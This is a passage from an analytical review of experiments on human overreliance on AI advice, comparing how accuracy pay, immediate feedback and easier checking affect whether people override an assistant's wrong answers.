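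*Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* argues that a more accurate AI can make for a worse team, because an AI's errors do harm only when people accept them. A team may do better with an AI that makes more mistakes overall if those mistakes fall on questions people would solve themselves and the AI is more reliable on the questions where people accept its answers. Checking changes which errors people accept without changing the AI.

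### What pay changes and what feedback changes

In the checking formula, accuracy pay raises the stake, and immediate feedback corrects the user's estimate of the error rate. The formula multiplies the stake by the estimated error rate, so each remedy has a larger effect when the other is present. For example, a hypothetical user values a right answer at 5 cents without any bonus, initially believes the assistant is wrong 10% of the time, and catches 40% of errors.

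| Value of a check | No bonus | 20-cent bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Believes the assistant is wrong 10% of the time | 0.2 cents | 1.0 cent |
| Has learned that it is wrong 50% of the time | 1.0 cent | 5.0 cents |

If a check costs 2 cents, neither accuracy pay nor immediate feedback makes checking worthwhile on its own, but the two together do. An experimenter who tested each one alone might wrongly conclude that both were useless. Study 3 cannot show whether pay and feedback combine in this way.

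Most people would also need more than six questions to learn the true error rate. Suppose a user's initial belief carries the weight of ten past answers, one of them wrong. The average treated participant opened the chat on three or four questions, and about half of the answers they saw were wrong. If each of these answers counts as much as each of the initial ten, the believed error rate rises from 10% to about 21% by the end. A check would then be worth about 2 cents, barely enough to cover its cost. A person could therefore learn sensibly from all the feedback and still accept nearly every answer unchecked.

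Feedback also teaches people about their own accuracy, which could lead them to rely on the assistant more. On the question without the chat, participants in Study 3 rated their confidence at 77.5% on average, but only 52.7% of them were right. If we read those ratings as probabilities, participants overestimated their accuracy by about 25 points. Under the acceptance rule, someone who learns they are worse at the puzzles than they thought should rely on the assistant more. The overall effect of feedback therefore depends on whether people lose more confidence in the assistant or in themselves.

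Neither accuracy pay nor immediate feedback gives people a reason to reject an answer that passes their check. Following correct advice still earns them the bonus and saves them the work of solving the problem themselves. The treated group accepted 92% of the correct advice.

### Shaw and Nave's explanation

Shaw and Nave explain their results through dual-process theory, which divides thinking into two types. System 1 is fast and intuitive and takes little effort, while System 2 is slow and deliberate. Daniel Kahneman made the terms famous in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. Shaw and Nave treat AI as a third system that reasons outside the brain.

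In Shaw and Nave's account, people usually start to deliberate when they notice a conflict or feel unsure. A fluent, confident answer from an AI weakens those signals, so people adopt it before engaging System 2. The planted errors should have been particularly easy to adopt, because they often matched the answer people already had in mind and so raised no conflict. Shaw and Nave describe the effect of pay and feedback as a "targeted reactivation of System 2", in which people pause, check the advice and reject it when it conflicts with other cues, while still benefiting from good advice.

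This account has much in common with the effort-based one. On The Capitol Forum's call, Nave said that people would probably multiply 1,347 by 12 for $100 but might not bother without pay, and he listed a strong enough incentive among the things that engage System 2. The preprint also acknowledges that deferring to a statistically better system can be the best choice.

But Shaw and Nave argue that the shift they observed is more than an attempt to save effort. They think the AI becomes the default source of answers, so people often never consider whether to check them. The effort account instead implies that a person who skips the check has in some sense judged that it isn't worth the trouble.

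The confidence ratings are evidence against one version of the effort account. A person who knowingly accepted a 50% chance of being right to save 5 cents' worth of effort should have reported about 50% confidence. Average confidence in Study 3 was 82.2% on questions where the chat was available, so few participants can have been making that trade. They could still have been weighing the effort of checking against its benefit, but overrated the assistant so much that checking seemed nearly worthless. The ratings also fit the idea that a confident answer suppresses doubt.

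The 30-second limit in Study 2 made it harder to solve a problem alone, so both explanations suggest that people would accept more advice under it. Yet people who opened the chat followed 72.3% of its wrong answers with the limit and 74.6% without it. They also followed less of its right advice, 67.4% with the limit and 80.3% without it. The pooled analysis instead suggests that people followed more wrong advice under the limit, about 80% of it. The limit also left people less time to type a question and read the reply, so this experiment is a poor test of either explanation.

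A better test would separate what people know about the assistant from how it sounds. Researchers could tell everyone the true error rate, then have the assistant give the same answers confidently to some people and hesitantly to others. If people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, the tone should make little difference. They should check more as the error rate or the bonus rises, and less as checking becomes harder. If Shaw and Nave are right, hesitant wording should make people check more even when the error rate, the bonus and the effort of checking stay the same.

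The messages people send to the assistant would be more informative than response times, because both accounts predict that people who check will take longer. Dolan quotes Shaw recommending that researchers look at what people ask as well as whether they follow the answer. Someone who pastes in the question and copies the reply is using the assistant differently from someone who asks it to go through the sum again.

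The effort account would benefit from such tests as much as its rival. Nobody can directly observe λ, the burden of effort, so a researcher could explain almost any rate of acceptance after the fact by assuming a suitable value. Holstein and colleagues acknowledge that effort is hard to measure and varies from person to person, and that real people are not perfectly rational like the agents in their model. The account can be tested only if a researcher changes the pay or the difficulty and predicts in advance which way behavior will move.

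### A trial that puts a price on consulting

*Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives* (Chupak, Loeb and Makowsky, 2026) describes a planned trial that should give more direct evidence, because it will separately record when participants consult the AI and when they accept its recommendation. Four hundred online participants will count objects in pictures over three rounds of 30 questions. Each right answer earns 25 cents, and each wrong answer costs 12.5, 25 or 37.5 cents, depending on the participant's randomly assigned group. The AI's recommendation is right two-thirds of the time. Participants click once to see it and can click again to fill it in as their answer.

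Everyone completes one round with the AI and one without. Before the third round, participants state the most they would pay to have the AI again. The computer draws a random price between 5 cents and $1.05, and anyone who offered at least that much buys access at that price. Since the offer doesn't affect the price, people have no reason to offer more or less than access is worth to them.

Chupak, Loeb and Makowsky predict that people will pay more for the AI when the penalty for a wrong answer is higher. The acceptance rule suggests that this is because extra accuracy is worth more when the stake is larger. Suppose a participant expects to get 18 of 30 questions right alone and 20 right by following the AI. Access to the AI is then worth 75 cents with the smallest penalty, $1.00 with the middle one and $1.25 with the largest.

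The prediction could fail among people who think they are more accurate than the AI and want it only to save effort. A higher penalty makes unchecked advice riskier for them, so they would value access less unless they could check the recommendations easily. The researchers ask participants to estimate both the AI's accuracy and their own, which should help distinguish this group from other users.

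The trial cannot compare accuracy pay with no pay, because every participant earns money for right answers and loses it for wrong ones. The registry entry also mentions no feedback after individual answers. The entry was last updated on 15 September 2026. It lists the trial as ongoing, with data collection due to end on 7 October, and gives no results. If people facing larger penalties pay more for the recommendations but fill in fewer of the wrong ones, the trial would give much better evidence than Study 3 that higher stakes make people check more without making them ask for advice less.

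## What accuracy pay does without feedback

In Shaw and Nave's Study 3, everyone who earned money for right answers also received immediate feedback. Other researchers have paid for accuracy without giving feedback, and their results conflict. These results are hard to interpret partly because money can have two effects. It can improve people's own reasoning, which would help even without AI, and it can make them more willing to reject an AI's answer. An experimenter who measures only how people perform with AI advice can't tell the two effects apart.

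### Money and the Cognitive Reflection Test

Researchers disagree about whether money alone improves CRT scores. Brañas-Garza, Kujal and Lenkei (2015), in *Cognitive Reflection Test*, combined 118 studies with 44,558 participants in 21 countries and found that monetary incentives had no effect on scores. Yechiam and Zeif, in *Revisiting the effect of incentivization on cognitive reflection*, re-examined a later version of that analysis. They also combined only the experiments that directly compared paid and unpaid people (2,836 participants) and found that payment improved scores slightly (d = 0.21). Here d is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary.

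Direct comparisons deserve more weight than comparisons between paid and unpaid studies. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues point out in *Cognitive Biases* that psychologists often pose such problems without paying for right answers, while experimental economists do pay. Paid and unpaid studies may therefore have different kinds of participants, which could easily hide a small effect of money.

When 42% of people solve a question unaided, as in Shaw and Nave's control group, an effect of 0.21 raises accuracy by about 8 percentage points. Their group that received both pay and feedback gained 22 points, with a margin of error of about 9. If pay had its usual effect there, it accounts for perhaps a third of the gain. The rest would have to come from the feedback, from people looking up answers, or from an unusually strong response to the bonus.

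Much larger sums don't seem to help much more. Enke and colleagues gave 1,236 university students in Nairobi the chance to earn up to $1.30 or up to $130, which was more than a typical student's monthly income. Students offered the larger sum spent about 40% longer on the problems and scored about 0.20 standard deviations higher on the CRT than those offered the smaller one. They did not do significantly better on any of the other five tasks, which included judging how likely it is that a woman with a positive mammogram has breast cancer. Their error rates still ranged from 40% to 90% depending on the task.

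This surprised people in the field. Enke and colleagues asked 68 researchers and students of experimental economics for predictions, and the average prediction was a 25% improvement in performance from standard to very high pay.

Enke and colleagues suggest that higher pay makes people rely less on their first intuition, but that on many problems they still don't know how to find the right answer. Accuracy pay that works on the bat-and-ball problem could therefore fail on a task where correcting an error takes more than noticing it.

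### Paying people whose AI is almost always wrong

Marcoccia and colleagues asked participants about small visual details in films, such as the color of the turtle in the animated film *Momo* or a character's hairstyle in *The Grand Budapest Hotel*. They chose details that people seldom write about online because a language model trained mostly on text is likely to invent them. Their model, Step 3.5 Flash, got these questions wrong almost every time. Participants could always answer "I don't know".

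Studies 2, 3 and 4 in the paper tested the effect of accuracy pay. The researchers randomly assigned about 200 people to each of four groups, with or without AI advice and with or without pay. Paid participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". Participants got no feedback on their answers. In Studies 2 and 3, people with access to the AI could ask to see its answer, chosen at random from three that the researchers had recorded in advance for each question.

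| Correct answers | No AI, unpaid | No AI, paid | AI, unpaid | AI, paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2 | 27.6% | 33.4% | 10.0% | 17.3% |
| Study 3 | 27.8% | 26.9% | 10.5% | 16.0% |
| Study 4 | 27.1% | 27.1% | 7.2% | 14.3% |

Pay raised the accuracy of people with AI advice in all three experiments, by between 5.5 and 7.3 points. Without AI, pay helped only in Study 2. (A summary sentence on Study 4 has this backwards, with "unavailable" where the figures show that pay helped when advice was available.)

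In these experiments, pay weakened the influence of wrong advice. Without pay, access to the AI eliminated 64% of the right answers people would otherwise have given in Study 2, 62% in Study 3 and 73% in Study 4. With pay, it eliminated 48%, 41% and 47%. Paid participants in the last two film experiments knew no more about the films than unpaid ones, but they lost fewer of their right answers. In Shaw and Nave's Study 3, by contrast, pay and feedback left the equivalent share of lost right answers almost unchanged.

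The statistical support for this is moderate. The benefit of pay was significantly larger with AI than without it in Study 3 (p = .026) and Study 4 (p = .011), but not in Study 2 (p = .576), where paid people also did better than unpaid people without AI. Marcoccia and colleagues set out mainly to study how often people say "I don't know", and they describe the accuracy comparisons in Studies 2 and 3 as exploratory.

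### Asking less or overriding more

Paid participants also asked for less advice. Their average number of requests over six questions fell from 5.44 to 4.93 in Study 2 and from 5.27 to 4.53 in Study 3. When an AI is nearly always wrong, people who see less of its advice will do better, even if they are just as likely to believe the advice they see.

In Study 2, people left the AI's answer unseen on 9% of questions without accuracy pay and 18% with it. If they got these questions right as often as people who had no AI, the extra unseen answers explain roughly 3.3 of the 7.3 points that pay added. The same calculation for Study 3 gives 3.2 of 5.5 points. The true share is probably higher, and could be the whole gain, because people presumably skipped the advice mostly when they already knew the answer.

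Study 4 rules out this explanation. The AI's answer appeared automatically next to every question, so participants in the AI groups did not choose whether to see it. Accuracy still doubled with pay, from 7.2% to 14.3%. The comparison includes every question and every participant, so it also avoids the main weakness of Shaw and Nave's override rates, which cover only people who chose to open the chat. It is the cleanest evidence that pay alone can make people override wrong advice.

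Marcoccia and colleagues do not report an override rate, but the AI answers they list help in estimating one. One of the 18, a green turtle, also appears among the responses they accepted as correct, so someone who copied every answer would have scored 5.6% on average. The score could be higher, because another AI answer describes white football shirts with blue trim, and "white" also counted as correct. The unpaid group scored 7.2%, hardly better than copying. With accuracy pay, right answers that people could not have copied from the AI rose from about 2% of all answers to about 9%.

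Paid participants also said "I don't know" on 7.1% of questions in Study 4, compared with 1.2% for unpaid participants. Together, the extra "I don't know" responses and extra right answers show that pay led people to reject the displayed answer on about 13 more questions in every 100, not counting cases where they gave a different wrong answer.

People who were paid for accuracy and saw the AI's advice still answered 79% of questions wrong. They gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and over the six questions they lost an average of about 39 cents. Paid people without AI lost about 4 cents on average, and anyone who typed "I don't know" six times would have broken even.

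Pay also had little effect on people's confidence. Marcoccia and colleagues asked about confidence in only one of their three studies, Study 2, where people with AI rated theirs at 75.9 out of 100 without pay and 73.5 with it. As in Shaw and Nave's Study 3, people became more careful without becoming less confident.

Probably few paid participants searched the web for the films, although they were at home and nobody recorded what else they looked at. Paid participants without AI had the same reason to search, and in Studies 3 and 4 they did no better than unpaid ones. An odd-looking AI answer could still have led a few people to check it.

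A more serious limitation is that almost all the advice was wrong. Someone who distrusted all of it would have done well in these experiments, so we can't tell from them whether pay leads people to override advice selectively or just makes them more suspicious in general. The penalty is another difference from Shaw and Nave's Study 3. The gap between a right and a wrong answer was 20 cents in both cases, so the stakes are equal under the acceptance rule, but people may mind losing 10 cents more than they enjoy gaining it.

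### A bonus that did not reduce overreliance

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind got a different result with a harder task in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). They recruited people on Prolific to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were factually accurate. Raters could research each sentence online. Some also had an AI assistant that broke the sentence into separate claims, searched the web, quoted evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict.

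In an appendix, Jain and colleagues report a test of a bonus for accuracy. Raters who completed at least six ratings and got at least 80% of them right earned a bonus equal to their hourly pay. One group worked unaided, another saw the assistant's evidence, reasoning and verdicts, and a third saw only its search results and quoted evidence. They compared each group with a similar one that had no bonus. The analysis covers the 280 sentences on which the assistant's confidence was lowest, where it was right about 60% of the time.

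The bonus seems to have helped unaided raters on the sentences the assistant got wrong, raising their accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1%. These sentences were harder for people too. Over all 280 sentences, unaided accuracy rose from 67.3% to 68.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The bonus did not protect raters from a persuasive assistant. Without the bonus, raters who saw the assistant's reasoning and verdicts correctly judged about 45% of the sentences the assistant got wrong, judging from their accuracy on the whole set, compared with 61% for unaided raters. With the bonus, raters who saw this assistant's output still did significantly worse than unaided raters.

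The published model estimates are in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of a right answer, so they can be added and subtracted. When the assistant was wrong, its reasoning and verdicts lowered raters' log-odds by 0.77 without the bonus and by 1.11 with it. This difference of 0.34 equals the amount by which the bonus raised unaided raters' log-odds, so the bonus appears to have left assisted raters' accuracy almost unchanged in these cases.

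Raters who saw only search results and quotations showed no overreliance, with or without the bonus. Without the bonus, they got 64.0% of sentences right when the assistant was wrong and 79.3% when it was right, compared with 61.5% and 71.3% for unaided raters.

This is weaker evidence against accuracy pay than it appears. The gain among unaided raters only just reached statistical significance (p = .049), and Jain and colleagues made many comparisons. If that gain was due to chance, the bonus did little except slow raters down. The two assisted groups with a bonus also worked a week later than their comparison groups, although each group had different participants.

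A bonus may add little when people are already trying, and Jain and colleagues had done a good deal to motivate all the raters. In the instructions, they explained why checking facts matters, urged raters to put quality before quantity and warned them that the assistant could be wrong. They also paid by the hour, so raters couldn't earn more for their time by copying the assistant's verdict, as they could in a task with a fixed fee.

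### An earlier experiment with mazes

Jain and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier finding that higher pay reduces overreliance. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) asked 114 people to find which of four exits led out of a large maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit. Each person earned 1 cent per correct maze in one half of the experiment and 50 cents in the other, in random order.

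People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct maze paid 50 cents than when it paid 1 cent. The estimated difference was 0.93 (95% interval 0.41 to 1.46). If this is in log-odds, as the size of the paper's other estimates suggests, the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion were about 2.5 times as high at 1 cent as at 50 cents.

Vasconcelos and colleagues gave participants no feedback during the test, but they did during a training phase, in which the AI also made mistakes. Participants therefore knew that the AI was fallible before they began the paid mazes, which should make a bonus more effective. Because the experiment tests higher pay after a little feedback, it doesn't isolate the effect of pay as well as the film experiments do. Each participant also saw only about two wrong suggestions at each level of pay, and the comparison between 1 cent and 50 cents was obvious to them because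 everyone experienced both.

Half of the participants saw the AI's proposed route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall, so people could find the error by following it. Highlighting reduced overreliance by 2.47 on the same scale, more than twice the effect of a fiftyfold increase in pay.

### Paying people to solve problems alone

Accuracy pay rewards a correct answer whether it comes from the person or the AI. Holstein and colleagues tested whether people would rely less on AI if they also earned money for doing the work themselves. They gave 180 people five minutes to identify the objects in 30 distorted photographs, choosing from 16 categories. For each image, people saw the AI's answer and confidence level, then chose whether to accept the answer or solve the problem themselves.

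Everyone earned money for accuracy, so the experiment can't compare accuracy pay with no pay. The control group earned 6 pence for each correct image. A second group earned 3 pence for each correct image, plus another 3 if they had chosen to solve it themselves. A third group also earned 3 pence, plus another 6 if they had solved the image themselves and the AI was unsure about it. The maximum was £1.80 in all three groups.

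| | Accuracy pay only | Bonus on every image | Bonus where AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer outright | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Accuracy, all images | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where humans beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Accuracy where the AI beat humans | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |

Both bonuses made people much less likely to accept the AI's advice outright, but overall accuracy barely changed. The targeted bonus raised accuracy by about 7 points on images where people tend to do better than the AI, while the bonus for every image produced no such gain.

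Perhaps so little changed because many people clicked "solve" and then submitted the AI's answer anyway, as the second row of the table shows. Some of them probably looked at the image and agreed with the AI. But others told the researchers they chose to solve images just to collect the bonus, even when they thought the AI was right.

If the first two rows are shares of all images, their sum is the share on which people submitted the AI's answer. This sum is 68% with accuracy pay alone, 58% with a bonus on every image and 52% with the targeted bonus. People followed the AI less with the bonuses, but the fall was far smaller than the drop from 50.5% to 13.0%.

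The results for images on which the AI was better than humans fit this reading. On these images, the bonus for every image cut outright acceptance of the AI's answers from 73% to 30%, and the targeted bonus cut it to 52%. Holstein and colleagues call this underreliance, meaning that people failed to use advice that would have helped them. Yet accuracy on these images went up. If people had ignored the AI's advice, they should have made more mistakes, so many of them were probably still using its answers.

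The accuracy differences are also less certain than the paper suggests. Holstein and colleagues report them as statistically significant, with a t statistic of 5.04 for the targeted bonus's effect on overall accuracy. A t statistic is a difference divided by its standard error, and researchers usually look for a value of about 2 or more. But they also report an effect size of d = 0.09 for the same difference. For two groups of n people, t is normally d × √(n/2), which is about 0.5 with 60 people per group. For the 7-point gain, where d = 0.25, it is about 1.4.

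The analysis gave some participants more weight than others and may have treated those weights as extra people. The fall in outright acceptance is large enough that it would remain after correcting for this. The 7-point gain might not, and it needs to be tested in a larger experiment before anyone designs a pay scheme around it.

### Why the results differ

The film and fact-checking experiments had nearly opposite results. Accuracy pay helped people answer questions about films when they had wrong advice, but in two of the three experiments it did not help them otherwise. It may have helped fact-checkers when they worked alone, but not when they had a persuasive assistant that was wrong.

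The tasks partly explain this. People can't remember the color of a turtle they never noticed, however hard they try, so pay could do little to improve accuracy when they answered alone. Among unpaid participants, those with AI advice got far fewer answers right than those without it, so many were evidently giving up answers they knew. Pay could persuade some of them to stick with their own memory. A bonus has more scope to improve unaided work in fact-checking, where searching longer can turn up new evidence, and on CRT puzzles, where effort also helps.

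Checking was also harder in some experiments than in others. Someone who doubts a claim about a medical treatment may have to read several websites and decide which to trust, rather than do a quick sum. The maze experiment gives the best evidence that the difficulty of checking matters, because Vasconcelos and colleagues varied both pay and the ease of checking on the same task, and easier checking had the larger effect.

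How people earn accuracy pay may matter more than how much they can earn. Ten cents per answer was enough to change behavior in the film experiments, while the DeepMind raters could earn an extra hour's pay and showed no less overreliance. The raters' bonus was all or nothing, so the incentive depended on how close a rater was to 80% accuracy. Over 20 ratings, a person who is right 70% of the time has a 24% chance of reaching the threshold, and improving to 75% raises that chance to 41%. That is a strong reason to try harder. A person who is right 60% of the time has less reason, because improving to 65% raises the chance only from 5% to 12%.

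Raters who received no feedback couldn't know which of these positions they were in. Someone who wrongly believed they were already at 90% would have expected the bonus without any more checking. Paying for each answer, as Marcoccia and colleagues did, avoids this problem because every answer counts equally.

The form of the advice also differed. The film AI answered in a sentence or two, sometimes with an invented detail. The DeepMind assistant presented claims, cited sources, reasoning and a verdict, which could easily have made raters think someone had already done the checking. Jain and colleagues found no significant overreliance among raters who saw the verdict alone, but did find it among those who also saw the evidence and reasoning, or a confidence score. In their experiment, showing raters the evidence without the reasoning or verdicts prevented the harm that a bonus of an hour's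 pay had failed to reduce.

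## What immediate feedback does, with and without pay

Accuracy pay gives people a reason to check an answer, but without feedback they never learn whether the check worked. In a study by Marcoccia and colleagues, people paid for accuracy kept asking an AI for answers to most questions, even though it was nearly always wrong. A few rounds of feedback would probably have discouraged them. But feedback can also change how people see their own reasoning and the questions, and only some of these changes lead to selective override.

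### What people can learn from being wrong

Someone who follows the assistant's "10 cents" and then reads "incorrect" may trust the assistant less. That alone would lead them to trust all its answers less, because they know it makes mistakes but not which answers are wrong. Their distrust becomes selective only if it leads them to check the answers and they are able to do so.

They may instead doubt their own first impression. In the bat-and-ball problem, this helps them reject the planted error, because "10 cents" was probably their first thought too. But when they disagree with the assistant, doubting themselves pushes them toward its answer, whether it is right or wrong.

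A third lesson is that the questions contain a trap. People who look for the trap will reject more wrong answers and still accept right ones, and they will do better when they answer questions without an assistant. The lesson may not help much on questions with no trap.

Finally, being wrong is unpleasant, and people may try harder to avoid it, much as they would for a bonus. Shaw and Nave cite a 1996 review by Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi as a precedent for the higher unaided accuracy in Study 3, but that review also found that feedback can harm performance.

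| Effect of reading "incorrect" | Wrong advice | Right advice | Questions without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less belief in the assistant | Rejected more | Rejected more | No change |
| Less belief in one's first impression | Rejected more if it matches the impression, otherwise followed more | Followed more | Some improvement |
| Awareness of a trap | Rejected more | Followed about as often | Improvement |
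| Dislike of being wrong | Rejected more if people can check | Followed about as often | Improvement |

The results of Study 3 don't fit a simple loss of trust in the assistant, which would have led people to reject more correct advice and could not have improved their unaided answers. The results fit better if feedback made people aware of a trap or made them want more to be right, though accuracy pay could also have had the second effect.

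In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a study of interface design, participants followed right advice or rejected wrong advice on 61.8% of trials with a basic display and 66.9% with a more detailed one. The displays changed how often people followed the AI, but not how well they told right advice from wrong. Feedback could likewise raise an overall score by changing only how often people follow advice.

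### What feedback reveals about the assistant

In Study 3, the feedback was about the participant's answer, so people had to work out for themselves whether the assistant had been right.

| What the person did | Feedback | What it reveals about the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | Correct | It was right |
| Followed | Incorrect | It was wrong |
| Overrode | Correct | It was wrong |
| Overrode | Incorrect | It could have been right or wrong |
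| Left the chat closed | Either | Nothing |

In a failed override, a person rejects wrong advice but submits another wrong answer, so the feedback doesn't reveal the assistant's mistake. Someone who rejects the assistant's wrong answer of "10 cents", submits 15 cents and reads "incorrect" may decide that 10 cents was right. That would be reasonable if they already thought the assistant was right 90% of the time. In the treated group, people rejected about 8% of right advice and made failed overrides on about 5% of wrong advice. At those rates, someone who started at 90% should be about 93% sure that the assistant was right on this question. The feedback would wrongly increase their trust in the assistant.

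This was uncommon. In about one in 16 of the treated group's trials with the chat open, the person overrode the AI and then saw "incorrect". The small number of answers people saw was a bigger obstacle to learning.

### How much six answers can teach

Take again the user whose belief in the assistant is worth ten past answers, nine right and one wrong. If they open the chat on all six available questions and learn that three answers were right and three were wrong, their estimate of the assistant's accuracy becomes:

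(9 + 3) / (10 + 6) = 12/16 = 75%

The assistant was right half the time, but the estimate has fallen only from 90% to 75%. Even if all three mistakes came first, the estimate would not drop below 9/13, or 69%. The treated group got 64% right without help, so under the acceptance rule an average member with this belief should still follow the assistant without checking, even if solving the puzzle took no effort.

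The result depends heavily on how firmly the user held the original belief. The table shows three users who all start at 90%.

| Weight of the starting belief | Estimate after three right and three wrong | Answers needed to fall below 64% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 answers | 60% | 4 |
| 10 answers | 75% | 19 |
| 100 answers | 88% | 186 |

Someone who uses a chatbot every day doesn't necessarily belong in the bottom row, because they may have a firm belief about its accuracy in general but only a vague one about its accuracy on trick puzzles. A few errors could change their mind about the puzzles while they go on trusting it for everything else.

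### Feedback without pay

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested feedback without accuracy pay. In the first three experiments, American undergraduates answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, such as whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if it shrank to the same size. Each student then discussed five of the questions with an assistant, running on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, that argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned. The first four conversations gave the assistant a track record, and in the fifth it always argued against the student's original answer.

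In the third experiment, Jones and colleagues randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not, and to an assistant that was either right or wrong in all of the first four rounds. Students who got feedback learned the correct answer after each round and whether they had been right. The last question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. About half of the students talked with the assistant.

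| Followed the wrong advice in the last conversation | Assistant previously right | Assistant previously wrong |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

With feedback, students relied far more on the assistant that had been right, whereas the assistant's record made no significant difference without feedback. Jones and colleagues tested this interaction (p < .001) but not the effect of feedback in each column. However, with about 50 students per cell, each column's difference of 27 to 29 points has a margin of error of about 18 or 19 points, so both effects are probably real.

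Feedback therefore made students less likely to follow wrong advice from an assistant with a bad record, but more likely to follow it from one with a good record. It was reasonable to trust an assistant that had been right four times out of four, but these students gave up correct answers they had been almost certain of, which is overreliance even under the strict definition. A good commercial chatbot is more like the assistant that was usually right. Most feedback on its answers would be "correct", which could make its occasional errors more persuasive.

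The students without feedback did notice some of the assistant's errors. When it disagreed with them in the first four conversations, they adopted its answer 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. But the errors they resisted apparently didn't make them warier of its later advice. Jones and colleagues suggest that students were sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable. Feedback may have given other students the confirmation that these students lacked. It might add less on the CRT, where anyone who adds up the two prices already has proof of whether an answer is right.

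### An assistant that is right half the time

The first two experiments by Jones and colleagues included an assistant that, like Study 3's, was right half the time. The 123 students in the first experiment received feedback, and the 128 in the second did not. The researchers ran the experiments at different times, so this comparison is weaker than the randomized one. This time, students were very unsure about the last question, and the assistant's answer to it could be right or wrong.

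| Followed the advice in the last conversation | Always right before | Right half the time before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Without feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |

Students who received feedback began to resist the assistant that was right half the time. Over the first four conversations, the share who adopted its answer when it disagreed with them fell from 77% to 54%. This decline was faster than one would expect from a user whose initial belief about the assistant carried as much weight as ten of its answers, although following the assistant is not the same as believing it is accurate. The share rose to 80% on the last question. Students had answered the earlier questions with great confidence, so they could fall back on their own answers when they distrusted the assistant, but they were close to guessing on the last one.

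These experiments also hint at how selectively students followed advice. When students received feedback and the earlier advice had been right half the time, they followed 71% of wrong advice on the last question, and the published totals imply that they followed about 87% of right advice. After the advice had been wrong four times in a row, they followed roughly three-quarters of wrong advice and only about half of right advice. These percentages are very rough, since each is based on about 20 students. But in the students' confidence ratings, the advantage of right over wrong advice was significantly larger after a mixed record than after a consistently bad one (p = .023).

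Jones and colleagues had predicted this. People may dismiss an assistant that is always wrong without considering its arguments, but they have to judge each answer from one that is sometimes right. If so, an assistant that is right half the time is unusually well suited to teaching people when to override it, and Study 3 may overstate the effect feedback would have with a more reliable one.

### How people judge an AI without feedback

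*Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) found that people who get no feedback judge an AI partly by how often it agrees with them. Its 301 participants predicted whether people at speed-dating events wanted to see their dates again. Each participant could earn a $1 bonus if one randomly chosen prediction was correct, so they had accuracy pay but no feedback.

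Lu and Yin first showed people 20 cases on which most felt confident. They designed three models that agreed with the majority's prediction on 40%, 70% or 100% of these cases, but all three were right exactly 70% of the time. People then saw identical advice on ten harder cases. The more often a model had agreed with people earlier, the more they followed its advice, both when it was right and when it was wrong.

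This habit would be particularly harmful on the CRT. A user who thinks "10 cents" and then gets the same answer from the assistant may trust it more because they share a mistake. Immediate feedback that the answer is incorrect would reveal the mistake, while more accuracy pay would not.

In a second experiment with 466 people, Lu and Yin disclosed the model's overall accuracy on the first 20 cases, either 50% or 80%. People then based their reliance on that figure, and their agreement with the model no longer had a clear effect. A summary of past performance can therefore correct a misleading impression, although it doesn't show people which answers were wrong.

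### Feedback followed by pay

*Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms* (Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the effects of feedback carry over to paid work. The 493 participants read descriptions of people sentenced in Pennsylvania and predicted whether each would be rearrested within three years. They made a prediction, saw an algorithm's, and could then revise their own. In the first 15 cases, about half the participants, chosen at random, learned the true outcome after each case. In the next 15, everyone earned money for correct predictions but received no feedback.

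Feedback reduced reliance on the algorithm even though all participants had money at stake. In the second block, participants whose algorithm had mostly disagreed with them on hard cases in the first block agreed with it 66% of the time if they had received feedback earlier and 76% of the time if they had not (p < .04). Fogliato and colleagues found similar drops in the other groups.

The results don't separate right advice from wrong, so the drop could mean that participants rejected mainly wrong advice or that they distrusted all of it. There is some reason to suspect general distrust, because nobody can reliably tell from a short description whether a person will be rearrested. Feedback could therefore show participants that the algorithm made mistakes without helping them spot the next one. The algorithm had been right 66% of the time on test data, while participants got 73% of easy cases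 and 45% of hard ones right, so some may have rejected advice that was better than their own judgment. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey described algorithm aversion, the tendency to avoid algorithms after seeing them err.

Fogliato and colleagues also varied the rewards, paying some participants twice as much for correctly predicting a rearrest as for correctly predicting no rearrest, and others the reverse. This had no detectable effect. But every participant earned something for accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show whether feedback works better with pay than without it. Jones and colleagues paid nobody for accuracy, so their experiments can't show this either.

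### What the first question could reveal

In Study 3, people answered the first question before getting any feedback, so a difference between the groups on that question would reflect only the money or the expectation of feedback. Shaw and Nave average the Study 3 results over the whole sequence of questions and don't report the first one separately.

Expecting feedback may not make students much more careful with advice. In the first conversation of the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, students who were going to get feedback adopted right advice that contradicted them 74% of the time, compared with 65% for students who were not. For wrong advice, the figures were 61% and 59%. However, these groups were small, and students may not have known that feedback was coming.

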